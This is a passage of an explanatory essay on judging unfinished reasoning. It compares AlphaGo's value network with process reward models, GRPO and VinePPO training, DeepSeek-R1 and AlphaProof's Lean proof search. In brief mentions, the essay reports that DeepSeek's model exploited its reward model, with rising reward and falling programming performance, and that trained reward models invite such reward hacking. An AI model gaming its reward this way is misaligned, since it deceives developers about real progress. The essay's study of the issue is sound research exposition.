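A checker judges only finished work, so a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives its one reward. Go has the same problem. As Jang explained to Dwarkesh, the game gives no local reward for a good move, and the rules determine the winner only at the end. But strong human players stop dozens of moves earlier because both can see who has won. AlphaGo's value network learned to do this, and researchers have tried to train models to judge unfinished reasoning in a similar way.

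### How AlphaGo learned to judge positions

The value network estimates the average result of the games that a given policy would play from a position:

v(s) = E[z | s, p]

- s is the position.
- p is the policy that chooses the moves for both sides.
- z is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- E stands for the average over all the games that could follow.

Silver and colleagues would have preferred to use a position's value under perfect play, but nobody can compute that for Go. They instead used its value when the policy network from AlphaGo's self-play stage plays both sides, because that network was their strongest player without search.

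The first attempt trained the network on complete games between human players. The network's mean squared error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones, because it had memorised the results of the training games. Consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so a 200-move game supplies 200 very similar examples with a single label.

To prevent this, the researchers took each of the network's 30 million training positions from a different self-play game. In each game, the network that imitated human players chose the moves up to a random point, one random legal move followed, and the stronger self-play network played both sides to the end. The researchers kept only the position just after the random move and the game's result. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network had almost stopped memorising.

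One evaluation by AlphaGo's value network was nearly as accurate as averaging the results of many games played out by the self-play network, and took 15,000 times less computation. With the value network and no rollouts, AlphaGo was still stronger than every other Go program. AlphaGo Zero later kept the same squared error, between predicted and actual game results, as one term of its loss.

Go made this unusually easy. Every position fits on the same 19-by-19 grid, so the network's input never changes size, and similar shapes of stones recur from game to game. The rules give every finished game an exact result. Generating games takes only computing time, so the researchers could generate 30 million and keep one position from each. With reasoning, the "position" is a problem followed by a text of any length, and a result is available only for problems that a person or program can check.

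### Where the labels for a step come from

A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step from 0 to 1. Training one requires a label for each step. Researchers have mainly obtained these labels from people, sampled completions of the solution, or another model.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) hired people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. A step was positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. Labelling stopped at the first negative step. A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so steps scored at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.405.

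Steps that come after the first mistake in a solution are awkward to label as correct or incorrect. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that wrongly calculates x = 2 when x is 3. The next steps may follow the rules of algebra while using the wrong number, and it is debatable whether they are correct. Go doesn't have this problem, because a position reached after a blunder has a value like any other position.

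Lightman and colleagues compared their PRM with an outcome reward model, which learns to predict whether a whole solution is right. In training the outcome model, they gave every token in a solution the same target, much as every position in a game had the same label in AlphaGo's first attempt. They then had a model write 100 solutions to each question from a set of recent science and mathematics exams, and used each reward model to pick the solution it scored highest. The PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model's choice and 61.3% for the most common answer.

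Lightman and colleagues think the PRM did better because of credit assignment, which means working out which steps caused a result. On hard problems, nearly every solution contains an error, so learning that another one is wrong adds little information. A step label also shows where the error is. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found the two kinds of label about equally good on grade-school problems, perhaps because it used far fewer step labels. Neither result settles whether step scores make good training rewards, since Lightman and colleagues used theirs only to choose among finished solutions.

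Paying people to label reasoning steps is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels them automatically. It defines the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer". A language model completes the solution from that step eight times, and a program checks each final answer against the answer key. These completions are like the rollouts in earlier Go programs. The step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still describes these as the two common choices.

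The remaining option is to ask a strong language model whether each step is correct. *VersaPRM* (2025) requires a good step to be accurate, easy to verify, consistent with what came before, and sensible to try, even if that line of reasoning eventually fails. The judge in *AgentV-RL* (2026) lists what it needs to check before checking the items one at a time.

In a few fields, software can check reasoning steps. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step of a logic problem into a separate statement and uses Z3, an automatic logic solver, to test whether each statement is valid. For program code, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that derives step labels partly from running the code.

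### Six completions out of eight, then two

Suppose a model has to multiply 48 by 52. It first writes 48 as 50 − 2 and 52 as 50 + 2. From there, six of eight completions reach the right answer, 2,496, so the step's soft label is 0.75. Next it writes that the product is the sum of 52 copies of 48. In most completions from this point, the model writes out a long addition and miscounts the terms. Only two of the eight reach 2,496, so the second step's soft label is 0.25.

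The second step is true despite its lower score, which means that this model is now less likely to finish correctly. A model that never loses count would succeed every time from either step. The hard label is 1 for both steps, so it does not reflect the difference.

A wrong step can also score well. If the model had written 52 as 50 + 3 and seven of eight completions had corrected the error, the soft label would be 0.875, higher than for either of the correct steps.

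*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a process reward model (PRM), which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. Training on completion labels produces a value model, even if its builders call it a PRM.

AlphaGo's value network also measured a particular policy's chances of winning, but this is less of a problem in Go. As the players get stronger, the values approach those of perfect play, where every position is either won or lost, so a blunder that loses a won position shows up clearly. But a perfect model could recover from any mistake in a written solution. As the completing model improves, the labels for all steps therefore approach 1 and become less useful for telling good steps from bad ones.

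With a weak model, the hard label can instead mark a correct step as wrong, because all eight completions may fail. If the model succeeds only 10% of the time from a correct step, this happens in 43% of cases.

Estimates from eight completions are also noisy. If the model's true chance of success were one half both before and after a step, it would still get at least six successes before the step and at most two after it about 2% of the time. This is rare for any one step, but Wang and colleagues labelled the steps of roughly 440,000 solutions for *Math-Shepherd*. More completions would reduce the noise but require more computation, and *R-PRM* (2025) already lists the computation needed for completions as a drawback of the method.

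Some researchers reward progress instead of the chance of success itself. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes adding a term for how much a step changes a reference model's chance of success. In the multiplication example, if that model had the same success rates, the second step would get −0.5. This separates a step's contribution from the position it started in, so a step that makes no progress gets no credit just because the solution was already going well. But the term still measures how useful the step is to the reference model, so a correct step can score below zero.

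### Right answers with wrong steps

An answer checker ignores the steps, which matters only if right answers often follow from wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected solutions by twelve openly available language models and had people with doctoral-level mathematical training find the first error in each, if there was one. The table covers only solutions with the right final answer:

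| Problem set | Level | Right answers with at least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

On the hardest set, an answer checker would have given full reward to more flawed solutions than sound ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates for current systems may be quite different. The errors were also hard to find. At least three experts had to agree on each solution, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three agreed even after five had reviewed them.

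Training on final answers can still work when some solutions with right answers contain mistakes. Winners at Go make mistakes too, but self-play still improves the player because good moves lead to wins more often than bad ones over many games. Averaging over many solutions should likewise favour correct steps, as long as they lead to right answers more often than wrong steps do. It won't remove a habit that produces the right answer every time, such as guessing a pattern from small cases without proving it.

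Most process reward models (PRMs) miss the errors in solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps, although they ought to catch them. When Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on such solutions, the one from *Math-Shepherd* located the error in 13.9% of them on average, and one trained on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* located it in 38.2%. Completion labels are poorly suited to this task because some of the eight completions sampled from a wrong step may well reach the right answer, as the original solution did, and the step then gets a hard label of 1.

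### Choosing answers and finding errors

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, built a PRM from completion labels and were disappointed with it. To find out why, they trained 7B models on labels from different sources and gave each model two tests. In the first, the model had to choose the best of eight solutions, and only the final answer counted. In the second, *ProcessBench*, it had to find the first error in a solution or recognise that there wasn't one. *ProcessBench* is scored by F1, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones.

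| Source of labels | Training examples | Best of eight: right answers | Finding errors: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A model's judgment, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even though there were fewest of them. The Qwen completion labels were slightly better for choosing answers. The researchers explain that the answer-choosing test penalises a PRM for correctly giving a low score to a right answer with faulty reasoning. No model in the table chose better than a simple vote among the eight solutions, which was right 66.2% of the time.

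The completion labels were worst on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the Qwen completions marked an error in 59% of the solutions that had none, compared with 13% for the PRM trained on human labels. One would expect this if many correct steps in hard problems were labelled as errors because all eight completions failed.

The best way to combine step scores also differed between the two kinds of PRM. With labels from people or a model judge, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked best. With completion labels, using only the score after the final step worked better. That makes sense if each score is a forecast, since the last forecast is based on the whole solution.

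Choosing PRMs by how well they pick answers may even push them away from judging steps. Several public PRMs behaved largely like outcome reward models, giving a solution's lowest score to its final step, which states the answer, more than 40% of the time.

To fix this, the researchers kept only the solutions for which the completions and a model judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. PRMs trained on a larger set filtered this way scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench* with 7B parameters and 78.3 with 72B, although OpenAI's o1-mini reached 87.9 with only instructions to check each step. The same team built *ProcessBench*, so an independent test would be more convincing.

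Better step scores still did little to help choose among finished solutions. The 72B PRM picked a right answer 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for an outcome reward model of the same size. AlphaGo needed a value network to evaluate unfinished games, so methods that use step scores during training or in the middle of a task are a closer comparison.

### Value networks inside language-model training

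Language-model training once routinely included a value network. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains one alongside the language model and uses it to assign credit to each step. Without a reward between steps, the credit is essentially the value after the step minus the value before it. GRPO gives every step in an answer the same credit, yet it often works as well or better. This is odd if credit assignment matters as much as Lightman and colleagues think.

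Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, suspected that the value networks predicted poorly. To measure a step's true value, they ran 256 completions from it. They compared the value network's predictions with these measurements while training a 7B model on competition mathematics problems.

For most of the training, the network did little better than chance at picking the highest-value step from five possible next steps that the researchers sampled. Yet its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in results, which by the usual statistic made it look well trained. It may have learned mainly to tell easy problems from hard ones, which would explain much of the variation without helping it compare steps within one problem.

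The network's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suggest that it had memorised the early steps, which resemble the training data, and couldn't generalise to the later ones, which vary more. AlphaGo's first value network had also memorised its training data, and training on new games fixed the problem.

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the value network with a method called VinePPO, which runs nine completions from each step and uses the share that succeed as the step's value. This is possible because a model can resume writing from any point, just as a Go program can set up any position. These values were within 0.05 of the true ones 70% to 90% of the time, whereas the value network's accuracy started low and reached only 65%.

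VinePPO also improved training, beating PPO, GRPO and several other methods on both sets of problems and with both models the researchers tried. With VinePPO, the 7B model matched PPO's best result in 2.8 times fewer training steps and about two thirds of the time, even though each step took up to twice as long. The 1.1B model needed nine times fewer steps and a third of the time.

So accurate values help a language model learn, even though the completions used to estimate them don't measure whether the reasoning is correct. The current model's chance of success is the right quantity for credit assignment because training is supposed to raise it. Zhang and colleagues' objection applies when someone treats that chance as a measure of correctness. Faults in the answer key also affect VinePPO, since a wrong step gets credit if it tends to lead to an accepted answer.

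AlphaGo used a value network because it needed 15,000 times less computation than rollouts of similar accuracy. VinePPO went back to rollouts because the value network for scoring partial solutions was inaccurate. Rollouts require much more computation when models reason at length. If a solution has ten times as many steps of the same size, it has ten times as many starting points and each completion is about ten times as long, so the completions require about a hundred times as much text. The solutions in the VinePPO experiments were short compared with the pages of reasoning that models write today.

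### Where step scores help

In *Math-Shepherd*, step scores improved training as well as selection. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model raised a 7B model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 81.8%, while rewarding each step instead raised it to 84.1%. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 31.3% with the outcome model and to 33.0% with step rewards. In both cases, the outcome model achieved about three fifths of the gain from step rewards.

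Using a PRM to choose answers brings similar gains. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) took 64 solutions to each problem and weighted each solution's vote for its answer by a PRM's score. The weighting raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on 500 MATH problems from 67.2% to 69.4%, and that of the smaller Gemma 2 from 54.7% to 58.2%. These gains are far smaller than those from judging positions in Go. DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and abandoned them.

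The case for step scores is stronger when an agent acts on websites, because each action takes time and a wrong one can lead to many more wasted actions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers have to score it by the chance of success, estimated from outcomes.

Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models Can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, trained a language model to estimate such values without any labelled results. The model learns to predict the next action and the state that would follow, and to explain in words how promising that state is. Value models of about 8B parameters trained this way raised web agents' success rates by more than 39%, to a level comparable with that of proprietary models.

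The method resembles Samuel's checkers program, which also learned from its own look-ahead. But Samuel anchored his scores with a fixed count of the pieces, and Mendes and Ritter have no such fixed term. The language model's knowledge of how websites work, learned in pretraining, may anchor the scores instead, and the higher success rates suggest that this knowledge was good enough for these tasks.

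*PRO-Step* (2026) applies PRMs beyond mathematics, training one for models that search through documents before they answer, with labels from a model judge. When a stronger model checked a sample of these labels, the two agreed closely on answers (0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and moderately on searches (0.52). Agreement was only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning, the kind of step that has no visible result. The paper notes that reasoning made up only a tenth of the sample and that the labels for answers and searches matter most to its PRM.

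A PRM can also go out of date. *SAPO* (2026) trained small models and their verifiers over several rounds, and all the verifiers got worse at selecting the best solution. AlphaGo Zero avoided this because its network trained on the exact results of new games. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a similar approach called PRIME, which derives step rewards from the final results alone and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest attempts.

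Updating the PRM also gives some protection against reward hacking. A PRM is as vulnerable to this as any other trained reward model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* objects that PRMs bring this weakness back at every step, after developers had removed it by using a fixed program to check the final answer.

### Value networks and process reward models compared

| | Value network in Go | PRM, labels from people or a judge | PRM, labels from completions |
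|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A board of fixed size | A problem and a text of any length | A problem and a text of any length |
| What the score estimates | The average result under a given policy | Whether the latest step is correct | A given model's chance of reaching the right answer |
| Source of the label | The rules of the game | An opinion about the step | An answer key, applied to a few completions |
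| Training data in the best-known example | 30 million positions, one per game | 800,000 steps | Steps from about 440,000 solutions |
| After a mistake | The position has a value like any other | Later steps have no clear label | The partial solution has a value like any other |
| As the player or model improves | Values approach won or lost | Correctness stays the same | Values approach 1 for every step |
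| Typical fault | Memorising games, until each position came from a different one | Missing errors, and disagreement about reasoning steps | Rejecting correct steps in hard problems and accepting errors the model can recover from |

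## Do language models need tree search, or only checked final answers?

AlphaGo had to judge unfinished positions because its search stopped long before the end of the game. A language model can write its answer to the end and have a checker judge it. This suggests a much simpler method than AlphaGo's. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well this method could work.

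### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, R1 and the simpler R1-Zero. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had pretrained on web pages and e-books. DeepSeek skipped the usual training on worked examples because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for format. A fixed program judged accuracy by comparing the answer with a key or running tests on code. Attempts earned the format reward by putting their reasoning between the required markers. The content of the reasoning didn't affect the reward. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because their correctness is hard to determine.

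At each training step, R1-Zero attempted 32 questions 16 times each. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. But AlphaGo Zero also had a search target for every move, whereas R1-Zero had only a reward for each attempt of up to 65,536 tokens.

### One group of sixteen attempts

R1-Zero learned through GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than the rest of its group:

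Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 have the right format. The format reward is the same for every attempt, so subtracting the mean removes it. The accuracy rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

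| Correct attempts out of 16 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each correct attempt | 3.87 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Advantage of each wrong attempt | −0.26 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −3.87 |

When only one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is fifteen times that of each success in a group where 15 of 16 succeed. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, even the tokens in a correct attempt's dead ends.

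The model then changes its weights to increase this quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − βD

- ρᵢ is the probability the model now gives to attempt i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt.
- clip keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
- D measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and β, which was 0.001, sets the penalty for moving.

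The ratio starts at 1 and changes because DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and used them for 16 updates. If ε were 0.2, a correct attempt would stop influencing the weights once it had become 20% more likely, which keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. DeepSeek set ε to 10, a far looser limit, for the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1. It found that a low limit discards the signal from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift but didn't keep it close to its starting point.

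According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per question than other methods, because it scores each attempt only by comparing it with the other attempts at the same question.

### Large gains where a program could check the answer

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The run used about 101,000 processor-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $202,000, excluding pretraining.

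DeepSeek-V3 makes a useful comparison because DeepSeek built it from the same base model with conventional methods:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
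| Editing code (Aider-Polyglot) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero did much better on the kinds of problem its checkers covered and much worse at following instructions. It hardly improved at fixing real software. DeepSeek explains that it had done little reinforcement learning on such fixes because testing them takes a long time.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To build R1, DeepSeek therefore added worked examples and a reward model for helpfulness. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training against the reward model led to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell.

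R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and the model increasingly checked earlier steps and tried second approaches. These habits partly replace a search. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, solved 9.3% of the AIME problems, and voting among 64 attempts raised this only to 13.4%. DeepSeek argues that voting helped little because separate attempts can't build on each other, whereas a reasoning model can find a mistake and go back within a single answer.

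### What DeepSeek tried first

DeepSeek had also tried AlphaZero's method. It prompted a model to divide its answers into marked steps and used a pretrained value model to guide Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) through the possible steps. It then trained both models on the solutions the search found and repeated the process, as in expert iteration.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) didn't work well at scale for DeepSeek, for two reasons. A text can continue in far more ways than a game of chess, so DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could add at each point, and the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a value model to guide every step, and it was hard to train one that could make fine distinctions between steps. Without better values, the search couldn't keep producing better training data. DeepSeek concluded that MCTS could improve answers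 when paired with a pretrained value model, but that repeated self-improvement through search remained difficult.

It dropped process reward models because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, hard to label steps correctly without expensive human work, and hard to prevent reward hacking once a trained model supplies the reward. Their small gains didn't justify the additional computation.

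Even the value network in PPO, GRPO's predecessor, seemed to add little. DeepSeek points out that a long answer may later contradict its own beginning, which makes the result hard to predict from the early tokens. In a test on competition mathematics, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual setting of λ, 0.95, but nearly as well at λ = 1, where it relies less on the value network. At that setting, PPO compares the final reward directly with the network's estimate at each token and ignores the estimates for later tokens.

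DeepSeek warns that its failures don't prove that these methods can't work. It also gives no scores for the failed MCTS runs, so readers can't tell how close they came.

### Jang's one useful move in 100 games

Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo, explained to Dwarkesh why it is hard to learn from final results alone. In his example, two almost identical Go programs play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 only because it made a single better move in one game. A method that imitates the winning side has to train on 30,000 moves, but only one of them would improve the program, and training on the rest reinforces what it already does.

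Detecting a small difference between two moves takes many games. If one move wins 51% of the time and another wins 50%, a program would need about 20,000 games with each before the difference was twice its typical error. Jang argues that tree search avoids this problem because, if its values are accurate, it improves the label for every move instead of working out which moves deserve credit for a win.

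He doesn't claim that learning from results fails. Millions of games can supply enough useful moves, especially if the method subtracts a baseline so that average play has little effect. GRPO's group average is such a baseline, but it applies only to whole attempts.

Patel added a comparison with pretraining, using the example of an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that has to complete the phrase "The sky is". If the training text supplies "blue", the model learns from it immediately, but a model that can only guess and find out whether it was right will need roughly 100,000 guesses to get its first success. According to Jang, AlphaGo's major advantage is that it learns from search, so it never has to begin by finding a rare success.

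Pretraining mostly solves this problem for language models, but not for all of them. DeepSeek's early experiments with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models didn't meaningfully improve results on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Its experiments with models of 32 billion parameters or more succeeded.

### Why AlphaGo's search rule fits text badly

Jang also explained why developers can't simply add AlphaGo's search to a language model. PUCT, the rule for choosing which move to examine next, depends on how often the search has already tried each move. A Go program tries the same few moves repeatedly, but a language model that writes several sentences as its next step will almost never write the same ones twice.

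If 100 simulations produce 100 different next steps, each step gets one visit. The exploration bonus is then a fixed multiple of the step's prior probability, and the "average" value is a single estimate. The visit counts are also useless as a training target, since each step would get a share of 1%.

Jang also suspects that PUCT would be too greedy with text, favouring obvious thoughts that are correct but don't help solve the problem. And in Go, a search can stop early because a value network can evaluate the position reliably. Patel suggests there is "no way" to judge a step of reasoning without solving the whole problem, but Jang thinks this is too strong. He expects looking ahead to work better in mathematics, where one can often see which paths are promising, than in a business negotiation.

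Recognising correct steps early could greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the model finds each one 10% of the time. It will then write a complete solution about once in 100,000 attempts. If each correct step could be recognised as soon as it appeared, the model would need about ten tries per step, or 50 in all. Without that ability, tree search has to follow every branch to the end, and it reduces the work much less. The weak value networks and unreliable step scores in language-model training are therefore a more basic obstacle to tree search than the number of possible tokens.

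Jang said "the jury is still out" on tree search for reasoning, and he expects researchers to return to it in some other form.

### DeepSearch and training plateaus

In 2023, *Tree of Thoughts* had a language model search over text by exploring several lines of reasoning, looking ahead and backtracking. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSearch* that most such methods search only while answering a question, so the model learns nothing from the search. They moved the search into training because the gains from ordinary RLVR tend to level off after a few thousand steps.

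DeepSearch changes AlphaGo's search in several ways that avoid the problems Jang describes. The model proposes a limited number of next steps, and each branch continues until it reaches an answer or a maximum depth. A program checks the answers, and DeepSearch uses the results to score the steps, so it doesn't need a trained value network. In a correct ten-step solution, the ninth step gets credit of 0.9 and the second only 0.2, because later steps are closer to the checked answer. If every answer is wrong, DeepSearch trains on the attempt in which the model was most confident.

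DeepSearch chooses where to search next by comparing all the unfinished branches of the tree at once, instead of starting from the root each time. It compares them by how well the preceding step has done, how uncertain the model is and how deep the branch is.

Searching on every problem would require too much computation, so Wu and colleagues typically searched only on problems where the model's success rate over four ordinary attempts was below 25%, meaning all four had failed. GRPO learns least from these problems. The method also stores any solution it finds so that it doesn't have to search for it again.

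A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, which Wu and colleagues report as the best result for a reasoning model of that size. Training it took 5.7 times fewer processor-hours than extending ordinary training. So tree search can be worth the computation when a developer reserves it for problems the model otherwise fails. But this was a small model working on problems with checkable answers, and DeepSeek's difficulties arose when it scaled up.

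### Strong Go without tree search

The Go program QZero has weakened the case that even games need search. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained it from random weights, without human games or any search during training. They used seven ordinary graphics processors for five months, whereas AlphaZero used more than 5,000 specialised chips for a much shorter time.

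QZero's single network estimates a value for every legal move. After each move, training adjusts that move's estimate based on how good the next position is for the opponent. If the position is worth 2 points to the opponent, the move should be worth −2. This is close to the method Tesauro used for backgammon. Early estimates from a random network are meaningless, so Liu and Wang began with an "ignition" stage in which the network learned directly from the results of finished games. They also gave a slightly higher reward for large wins so that the program would keep playing for points once the winner was clear.

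QZero reportedly plays at a level comparable to AlphaGo's, but the abstract doesn't say which AlphaGo, and in DeepMind's ratings the versions differed by as much as 1,700 points. If the result holds up, a program can learn strong Go without tree search. That wouldn't show that final results are enough, because QZero learns from an estimate after every move. Such estimates are easy to learn in Go, but language models lack them.

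### New ability, or better use of the old one?

Even if checked answers are enough to improve a model's scores, the training may only bring out abilities the model already had, as Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They found that base models could already produce the reasoning that models produced after RLVR. The range of problems the models could solve often narrowed as training continued. Six popular RLVR algorithms performed about equally well.

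Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy has risen from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve the first and would have a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model would solve only the first.

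GRPO could produce this pattern even with a faultless checker. At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct one, so the second problem rarely contributes to training. Meanwhile, training on the first problem keeps changing the weights used for both.

However, whether the base model "already" had an ability should be judged by how many attempts it would need to succeed. Having any chance at all is too weak a test, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text, just as a random Go player has some chance of playing a perfect game. By that test, AlphaZero's training added nothing either. Raising a success rate from one in a hundred to nine in ten saves a user time, but raising it to the same level from one in a trillion gives the user a solution that nobody would otherwise have seen.

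DeepSeek's results give Yue and colleagues some support. To prepare for R1, DeepSeek took correct answers from R1-Zero, rewrote them in a more readable style and fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of them. This version scored 59.0% on AIME, so a few thousand examples produced about 70% of the gain that took R1-Zero millions of attempts. A model can hardly learn much new mathematics from so few examples, so the training probably taught it mainly to use what it already knew, by working at length and checking its steps. However, DeepSeek still needed reinforcement learning to get those examples, because they came from R1-Zero.

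DeepSeek credits pretraining on a great deal of mathematics and code, which allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in the pretraining data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up part of its reasoning from them. To address this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. This makes it unlikely that copied reasoning explains all of the gains, but single-attempt scores can't show whether the model solves problems that its base never would.

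Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The model scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from R1. Distillation can't produce the strongest model, though, because it needs a stronger one to copy. DeepSeek expects that going beyond human ability will take better base models and more reinforcement learning.

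Wu and colleagues see tree search as a remedy because it covers possible solutions more systematically than separate attempts do. But every step in their tree comes from the model being trained, so the search can't reach a step the model would never propose, though it does use the model's attempts more efficiently. Their average accuracy also doesn't measure whether the range of problems the model can solve grew.

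*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues. A curriculum orders problems from easier to harder. If a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a checker will almost never have a success to reward. But if practice on easier problems raises that rate to one in a hundred, the model can start learning from the hard problem too.

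## Formal proof: the domain closest to a game

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing a proof in a formal language and having a program called a proof assistant check every step. AI researchers mostly use a proof assistant called Lean. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems in Lean with a method close to AlphaZero's.

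### Proving as a game for one player

At each point in a proof, Lean displays the current state, which consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. The user enters a tactic, a short command that changes the state. The proof is finished when no goals remain. A proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" goes like this:

| Tactic | Available facts | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | if P and Q, then Q and P |
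| Assume the "if" part | P and Q | Q and P |
| Split the goal in two | P and Q | Q; P |
| Take Q from the assumption | P and Q | P |
| Take P from the assumption | P and Q | none |

The tactics build a data structure that contains the whole argument, from the axioms to the conclusion. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects this structure. A tactic may contain bugs, but the kernel should reject any faulty argument that results. Users therefore have to trust the kernel but not the author of the proof.

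Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaProof plays this game. The state is the position and a tactic is a move. The program loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal, only the part with the longest proof counts. The proof above has four tactics but loses only three points, because each branch is three tactics long. The program loses ten more points if it splits a goal into parts that need two and ten more tactics, but only six if each part needs six, so the scoring favors dividing the work evenly.

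These splits bring back something like an opponent. A split in Lean succeeds only if every part has a proof, just as a move in Nim wins only if every possible reply leaves the player a winning position. AlphaProof's search favours the unproved part that looks hardest, much as an opponent would choose the reply that is hardest to answer.

Unlike a game, a proof search in Lean has no equivalent of a lost position. When a search runs out of time, the statement may be false, or the search may have missed a proof. During training, AlphaProof therefore chooses at random whether to try to prove the statement or its negation, and a disproof also counts as a definite result.

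### Which features of a game Lean has

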